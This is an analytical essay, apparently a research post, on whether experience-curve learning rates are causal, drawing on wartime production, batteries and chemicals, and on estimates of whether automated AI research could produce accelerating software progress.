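With w = 5, as in the study, a ten-year forecast has an expected squared error of (10 + 20)σ², where the 10 comes from future shocks and the 20 from error in the estimated slope. If a typical yearly shock is 10%, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. Moore's law has the same error formula, so when output grows this smoothly, even a very long record gives no reason to prefer one law over the other.

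Wright's law gains an advantage only if the growth rate of cumulative output varies. If growth averages r a year with a standard deviation of v, and the average stays the same in future, the second term is multiplied by r²/(r² + v²). With r = 10% and v = 1 percentage point, the term falls by 1%. If v is 10 points instead, the term halves, and the ten-year error falls from 30σ² to 20σ².

Variation on that scale is rare because a running total smooths out fluctuations. Even in American military aircraft procurement between 1942 and 1944, where monthly output growth fluctuated by 4.7 percentage points, Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative output growth fluctuated by only about 0.6 points.

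Alberth (2008) found that experience curves forecast vastly better than a time trend, in a test that measured the forecast horizon in doublings of output instead of years. By contrast, Funk and Magee (2015) found that technologies improved significantly before much had been produced. Magee and colleagues (2016) measured experience by yearly patents and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patents did not grow exponentially.

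### Production for the Second World War

To test whether producing more lowers cost, we need cases where output changed for some reason other than cost, as it did in the Second World War. American defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the army bought what the fighting required. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output also rose, levelled off and fell during the war, so cumulative output was less closely correlated with time than in most peacetime data.

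Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of wartime data. The first gives monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles, some from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of contract price indices by branch of the War Department. They estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with each product's cumulative output, and how much with a time trend common to all products.

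| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Exponent with a time trend | Time's share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 0.106 | 54% |

In the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond and colleagues found that experience and time contributed to falling costs in "roughly similar proportions". This is the best evidence that the experience curve is partly causal, since the army's need for tanks did not depend on tanks getting cheaper. It is also evidence that ordinary fits, which leave out time, exaggerate the effect of experience, since including time lowered the exponent by 44% for unit costs and contract prices.

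The figures on unit costs matter most for the feedback argument, because it depends on total cost falling, not just labour cost. These figures also give the lowest learning rate. The estimate is rougher than the one for labour, since each product has only two recorded costs and Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how many units firms had made before the war. When they tried a wide range of assumptions about this earlier output, experience kept some effect, and time's share of the fall in cost stayed below about 70% unless the assumptions were implausible.

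The contract prices are less reliable. Lafond and colleagues left out the Quartermaster Corps, which bought common goods such as clothing, because its prices rose while the other branches' prices fell. When they gave each remaining branch its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was too wide to exclude the original estimate.

Current output made almost no difference once time and experience were included. For example, Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car continued to fall. At Boeing's B-17 plant, by contrast, productivity stopped growing when the company cut production. The armoured car was more typical of the larger data set, which counts against the idea that experience curves are merely economies of scale.

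The time trend is harder to interpret. For labour hours it is 2.2% a month, or 23% a year, much faster than ordinary progress in an economy. It probably includes changes caused by the war, such as new machinery and methods that spread from one factory to another. Some progress that seems unrelated to a product's own output may therefore come from production elsewhere. Lafond and colleagues tested for this by adding total war spending to the equation, but found no consistent effect.

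Their data can't show how experience lowers cost, because they count as experience anything that grows with a product's cumulative output, including research on that product. Firms also mostly made fixed designs, and they were under extreme pressure to produce. Factories short of workers and floor space have unusually strong reasons to improve their methods, so the same increase in output might lower cost less in peacetime.

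### The Liberty ships

American yards built more than 2,700 standard-design cargo vessels, called Liberty ships, during the Second World War. Labour hours per ship fell so fast that economists treated the ships as a classic case of learning by doing. In 1965 Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and their organisations.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records to add data that earlier work had lacked on the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of the ships. Including the equipment changed the estimated learning rate considerably. According to Lafond and colleagues, most of the rise in labour productivity came from the additional capital.

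The effect of added equipment can be mistaken for learning. Suppose output per worker rises with equipment per worker to the power 0.3, a common assumption in economics. Doubling the equipment then raises output per worker by 23%, which reduces the hours needed per ship by 19%. Even if nobody learns anything, a yard that doubles its equipment per worker each time its cumulative output doubles will see its labour hours per ship follow Wright's 80% curve almost exactly.

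Higher output can still lead to additional equipment, since yards invest when they have orders. But the equipment costs money, so the total cost of a ship falls by less than the labour hours do. Binder found the same difficulty in American industry after 1947, where firms saved labour by using more capital for each unit of output.

Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the gain by lowering quality. The fall in hours per ship therefore overstates the fall in cost for a ship of the same quality. For most products, quality improves, so the measured fall in cost understates the real one.

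There is good evidence that people on a production line learn. Levitt and colleagues documented in detail how workers on one shift at a car plant benefited from what another shift had learned. How much they learn seems to depend heavily on how a firm manages its work. Searle (1945) found that in wartime shipbuilding, rates of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard.

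### Research in a chemical firm

Research can also produce an experience curve. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (2000), Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied 221 specialty chemicals at a Fortune 500 company. They had detailed records of costs and research, and could ask staff why particular costs had fallen. The link between cost and cumulative output was strongest for chemicals whose costs the company had made a specific effort to cut, mainly through research on the manufacturing process. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor guided that research.

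Cumulative output still mattered as a sign of future sales. Suppose a research project costs $100,000 and will save $1 a kilogram. For a chemical that sells 200,000 kilograms a year, the project pays for itself in six months. For one that sells 5,000 kilograms, it takes 20 years. A sensible manager funds the first project and rejects the second. Chemicals that have sold well usually go on selling well, so the ones with high cumulative output attract the research and get cheaper.

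This is still a feedback loop, but it works differently from learning by doing. A large order that everyone expects to be the last would give the company no reason to fund research, however much it added to cumulative output. A credible promise of future orders could lower costs before anyone made an extra unit. In an economy that keeps reinvesting, past and expected output would rise together, so the loop could behave much as it would under learning by doing. But the economy would have to spend resources on research, and a calculation that treats the savings as a free by-product of production leaves out that expense.

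Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, describe a formula that separates the two effects. Writing R for cumulative spending on research and b for its exponent, it is

c = c0 × (N/N0)^(−a) × (R/R0)^(−b)

Suppose a = 0.15 and b = 0.20, and research spending has always doubled when output doubled. A curve fitted without research spending will have an exponent of 0.35, which is a learning rate of 22%. If output then doubles while research spending stays the same, cost will fall by only 10%.

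Ouassou and colleagues call the distinction mainly philosophical if research and output move together, because the simple curve will still forecast correctly. They are right about extrapolation, but in a feedback argument the correct exponent depends on what the feedback loop increases. The exponent would be 0.15 if robots only built more robots, and 0.35 if the economy also expanded its research in proportion.

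### Solar panels and batteries

For renewable energy, attempts to separate the effect of production from other causes have given unstable results. Lafond and colleagues cite Papineau (2006), who compared several technologies across countries and found that the estimated effect of experience became much smaller when she added a time trend. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) saw similar drops. But when they also included research spending, the time trend mainly reduced the estimated effect of research, and the effect of experience stayed fairly stable. This suggests that production has some influence of its own, but it doesn't show how much.

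Ouassou and colleagues note that much of the historical improvement in solar panels came from semiconductor electronics. Panel makers would have gained from those advances even if they had produced less, so part of the 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output can't be an effect of making panels.

The evidence is better for electric car batteries. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 countries that accounted for over 95% of electric car sales between 2013 and 2020. Governments subsidised these cars by different amounts, and each battery maker supplied particular models, so a company whose batteries went into heavily subsidised cars gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. If its costs also fell faster, experience is the likely reason. China provided a further test by restricting its subsidies to cars with batteries from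 approved domestic suppliers.

After allowing for scale, input prices, experience in assembling cars and progress across the industry, they estimated a learning rate of 7.5%. In a later version of the study, Barwick and colleagues put it at 9.2%. The corresponding exponents are 0.11 and 0.14. Published learning rates for batteries that do not separate the causes are mostly around 20%. (Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the study infers them from car prices and a model of how companies set those prices.)

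In the earlier version, battery makers' own experience accounted for 35.5% of the fall in cost and industry-wide technological progress for 39.9%. The rest came from scale, input prices, battery chemistry and experience in car assembly.

Scrap is one way that experience lowers cost. When Tesla and Panasonic opened their battery factory in Nevada in 2017, they discarded 80 to 90% of what it made, and it took years to bring this down to 15%. At 85% scrap, a factory makes 6.7 cells for every one it can sell. At 15% it makes 1.2, so its production cost per good cell is 82% lower. This is a clear case of learning from production, but it is limited, because eliminating the remaining scrap would lower the cost per good cell by only another 15%.

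Barwick and colleagues also measured the feedback between lower cost and higher sales. They estimate that subsidies without learning would have raised total sales of electric cars by 30%, and that subsidies and learning together raised them by 170%, which is 60% more than the sum of their separate effects. The feedback is therefore strong enough to matter for policy. But at these learning rates, demand alone would make growth accelerate only if its price elasticity were at least 7.

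### What remains of the exponent

These studies imply a causal exponent of about 0.06 to 0.22 for a single product or producer, which is a learning rate of 4 to 14%. The upper end comes from wartime labour hours, so an exponent of around 0.1 is more plausible for total cost. Fitted exponents for similar products are typically two or three times as high.

The exponent for a whole industry could be higher, because producers learn from one another. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence of strong international spillovers between memory-chip makers, and of spillovers between wartime shipyards that could be quite large, depending on the measure. In a study that compares producers, such shared knowledge counts as outside progress, even if the industry's combined output created it. If combined output created all the industry-wide progress in batteries, and had doubled as often as each maker's own output,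 the exponent would rise from 0.11 to about 0.24, which means cost would fall 15% per doubling. An economy that expanded its research along with its production might even reach the fitted exponents, which average about a third.

All of these figures are far below the exponent of 1 that exponential progress on a fixed budget requires. Partial reinvestment is also less likely to accelerate growth. With a causal exponent of 0.1, each doubling of cumulative output must bring in at least 87% more resources for growth to accelerate, compared with 60% at a learning rate of 20%.

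Under full reinvestment, any positive exponent still leads to a singularity, and outside progress brings it closer. Suppose experience initially lowers cost at a rate f a year, and outside progress lowers it at a constant rate m. Solving the reinvestment equation with both effects puts the singularity at

t = ln(1 + m/f)/m

In the example with a first doubling of about one year and a learning rate of 20%, cost initially falls at 20% a year. If experience causes all of this, the singularity comes after five years. If experience and outside progress contribute 10% each, as the wartime split suggests, it comes after 6.9 years. If experience contributes only 1% and outside progress 19%, it comes after 15.8 years, but cumulative output would have to grow more than 10^26-fold by then, and physical limits would stop that growth long before.

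The delay is this short only if outside progress continues at the same rate. If outside progress stopped and experience alone lowered cost, the singularity would take ten years to arrive at an initial decline of 10% a year, and a hundred years at an initial 1%.

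## Whether AI research passes the threshold

Hardly any product halves in cost each time cumulative output doubles, so ordinary production fails the fixed-budget condition. AI software may improve that quickly each time cumulative research on it doubles. If so, AI systems that do AI research could meet the condition.

### The halving line for research

Software efficiency, A, is the amount of useful work a fixed set of computers can do when running AI. Better algorithms raise A, because the same chips can then run more copies of a system, or a more capable one. Cumulative research effort, R, is all the work anyone has done on those algorithms. Suppose A doubles r times whenever R doubles once, so that A is proportional to R^r. If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips never changes, the research they do each year is proportional to A. Therefore

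dR/dt is proportional to R^r

This is the equation for a product that people buy with a fixed yearly budget, with R replacing cumulative output and r replacing the experience exponent. The chips correspond to the budget, and an hour of AI research takes fewer chips as A rises. If r is 1, the number of chips needed for that hour halves with each doubling of cumulative research, and progress is exponential. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

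Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

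Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Forethought estimates that efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, and expects full automation to shorten this to a month or two, because a company could run millions of AI researchers. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in about 300 days. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 81 days.

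In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had earlier compared the possible outcomes to those of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out or grows depending on how many neutrons each neutron produces. He doubted that anyone could calculate the equivalent number for AI precisely. The comparison is also loose, because a chain reaction grows only exponentially, as in Hall's uranium example.

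While people do the research, r can be above 1 without progress accelerating. If their effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency grows r times as fast, which is still exponential growth. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort therefore gives an estimate of r before AI takes over the research.

### Research on chips

Computer chips have one of the longest records. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing each technology's yearly growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year, while the estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Research productivity therefore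 fell by 6.8% a year.

Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives the 0.2 in their summary table, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This number is also how many times research effort must double for transistors per chip to double once. Over those 43 years, transistors per chip doubled about 22 times and research effort about four times. The 0.2 that Forethought listed for Moore's law therefore corresponds to an r of about 5.

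If 0.2 were a figure for production, cost would fall by 97% with each doubling of output. People usually put the learning rate for chips at 20 to 30%, which means that cost halves after about two to three doublings. The exponent can vary greatly depending on what prices are compared with. For transistors, it was 0.85 when price was compared with output. Compared with research effort, it is 49.8/6.8, or 7.3, if that effort grew by 6.8% a year while transistor prices fell by 49.8%. Forethought cites similar figures for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for the chips used in AI, but warns that they may be too high.

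Research on chips is therefore far above the threshold. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figure is 3.1, compared with 0.2 for chips, which makes r about 0.32. These results differ so much that neither chips nor the whole economy is a good guide to AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also point out that research spending pays for equipment as well as people. If equipment stayed fixed and only the number of researchers grew, r would be lower.

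### Estimates for AI software

Most estimates of r for software come from researchers at Epoch AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covered five kinds of program. The table gives the central estimates, as Forethought reports them, and the 90% ranges.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
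| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions are compatible) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but three of the four ranges extend below 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate. *Estimating Idea Production* also warns that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably gives a much higher figure for chess than the more careful method. Some later estimates for AI use the same simple division, so they may also be too high.

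In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models and measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, and its 90% range, 1.1 to 3.2, was entirely above the threshold.

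They then measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With computing given two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research costs, research effort grew 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year, so r is ln 3/ln 3.2, or about 0.96. Changing the measure of research effort was enough to halve the estimate for language models and bring it below the threshold.

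Both measures are poor because they leave out relevant work. A count of papers on language misses some of the research behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, because its way of connecting layers came from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff leaves out academics, whose ideas the company also uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r, but nobody has good data on how much computing academics used.

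Forethought started from the earlier Epoch estimates and adjusted them by judgement. It thought r might be up to twice as high after counting improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and up to twice as high again after counting new capabilities. This gave a best guess of 1–4, which it halved to 0.5–2 to allow for a fixed number of chips. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25, but this value comes from the same research on idea production, so it is not independent support.

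The 2026 estimates rely heavily on older data too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1. They used a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, and assumed that research effort also triples, because staff and computing power had each grown at about that rate. They say that AI companies would need to publish how they divide research spending before anyone could estimate r much better.

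Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results and calculated how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. They found that, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But the averages they used imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work, as Chan and colleagues note. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed, and r stayed at 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

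### What algorithmic progress can show

The growth of software efficiency is hard to estimate, though easier than the growth of research effort. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests of AI systems into one scale to compare models that had never been given the same test. They then used data on training to separate the effect of better software from that of more computing power. According to Epoch AI's account of the result, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

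Other methods give estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly later models match an existing level of capability with less computing power. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, that are easy to improve on because their makers had used enormous computing power to compensate for inefficient algorithms.

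The next table shows what several of these figures would imply for r under two assumptions about research effort.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research effort triples each year | r if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The main training stage, 2012–2023 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | The most capable models | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 | 1.3 |
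| 16-fold | Catching up, low estimate | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | Catching up, high estimate | 3.7 | 2.3 |

A sixfold gain is therefore compatible with r above, at or below 1. If research effort grew more than sixfold a year, returns to research would be diminishing despite this rapid progress.

Anthropic has since provided evidence that software matters more than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. If the factor of overestimation has grown over time, outsiders have credited computing power with gains that came from software, and efficiency has grown faster than they calculated. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not affect the calculated growth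 rate.

Kaplan also published a curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss falls both when a company uses more computing power and when its software improves. It also leaves out the later stages of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lower loss is evidence of better models, but r can't be estimated from it without a record of the research that went into them.

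Dividing the two growth rates gives r only if both have been steady for some time. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Research effort has probably sped up too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

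These figures also measure the cost of training a model, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much research AI systems can do once they are running. Cheaper training lets a company build a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers the added capability equals. The number could be very large, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one.

### Computing power for experiments

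AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automation would multiply the researchers without adding any chips. Ho and Whitfill work out how much this could matter. They let research effort depend on labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K:

research effort = L^(1−s) × K^s

Here s is computing's share of research costs, about two thirds. If K is fixed, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 26%. Labour is proportional to A, so research effort grows as A^(1/3), which triples the threshold for r to 3. The central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, are all well below that.

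In that formula, enough extra labour can always make up for missing experiments, though at a worsening rate. If it can't, the limit is stricter still, and no value of r is enough for lasting acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. This would still be dramatic for a while, since software that had doubled in efficiency every six months would begin doubling every six days.

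The best reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Both inputs to research then double, so the threshold for r returns to 1. Forethought adds that AI researchers could plan experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, and learn more from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

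This reply works only if useful experiments can stay the same size. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% of the computing power of a full training run. A company with enough chips for one full run can then do at most 100 tests. More efficient software doesn't raise that limit, because the company uses the efficiency to train a more capable model and must test its ideas on larger models too. If tests on a model of fixed size remain informative, the company can do 200 tests when efficiency doubles and 400 when it doubles again.

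Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their results depend on the same assumption. Labour can replace computing power fairly easily in their basic model, but not in the version where experiments grow along with the largest models. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the two models.

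Past progress may also have relied on growing computing power in a way that estimates of r miss. The transformer greatly improves large models but helps small ones much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main training stage improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale, and with a fixed number of chips they would have no new scales to explore. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing. An explosion from software alone is impossible in their model, but this follows from the assumption, so it isn't separate evidence that such an explosion can't happen.

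Training also delays each new generation of models, as building factories would in an automated economy. Runs can last three months or more. Forethought suggests that companies could use some efficiency gains to shorten them. If efficiency improved 30-fold, for example, a run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Chan and colleagues agree that such methods could help but find no direct evidence of how much.

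### When several feedback loops combine

The number of chips will not stay fixed, because companies that earn more from better AI can buy more of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, examines such a loop, in which ideas raise output, output pays for machines, and machines produce ideas. His analysis corrects a faulty proof in a 2019 paper he wrote with two other economists. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the new proof in response to his prompts.

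In the model, output is proportional to A^σ × K^u, where A is now the stock of ideas for the whole economy, K is all machines including computers, and u is the share of production tasks that machines do. New ideas arrive in proportion to K^v × A^φ, where v is the share of research tasks that machines do. The strength of the whole loop is

γ = σ/(1 − u) × v/(1 − φ)

Growth becomes singular if the product of two factors is above 1. The first factor measures how strongly better ideas eventually increase the stock of machines, and the second measures how strongly more machines eventually increase the stock of ideas. A strong link can therefore make up for a weak one. For example, factors of 2 and 0.6 give 1.2, which is above the threshold even though a factor of 0.6 means that machines alone increase ideas less than proportionally.

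The model has no data in it, but Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy makes 1/(1 − φ) about 0.32. If σ is 1 and machines do all the research, the condition, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, is that machines must also do more than 68% of production tasks. If machines do only half the research tasks, they must do more than 84% of production tasks. So an r far below 1 doesn't rule out accelerating growth when machines and ideas feed back on each other, though feedback through factories would be much slower than feedback through software.

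Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the software loop is today, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI by Epoch's capabilities index, on which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress accelerates on its own only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

The best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if that report is accurate and AI made no difference at the start, each point raised productivity by only 9%. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48%, and r would have to be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. That threshold is within the range of r consistent with the figures on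 algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, r would have to be above 3.6. But they also expect each further point to add more to research than the last, as AI takes over more of the work.

Companies have begun to release the kind of data needed for better estimates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports how the company divides its computing power and how much of its research AI performs. Chan and colleagues cite its finding that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

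In November, AP (2026) reported an outside assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This shows that progress at the company has sped up, but r could still be below 1, because more research speeds up progress at any positive r. The assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), might have helped narrow the range. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.
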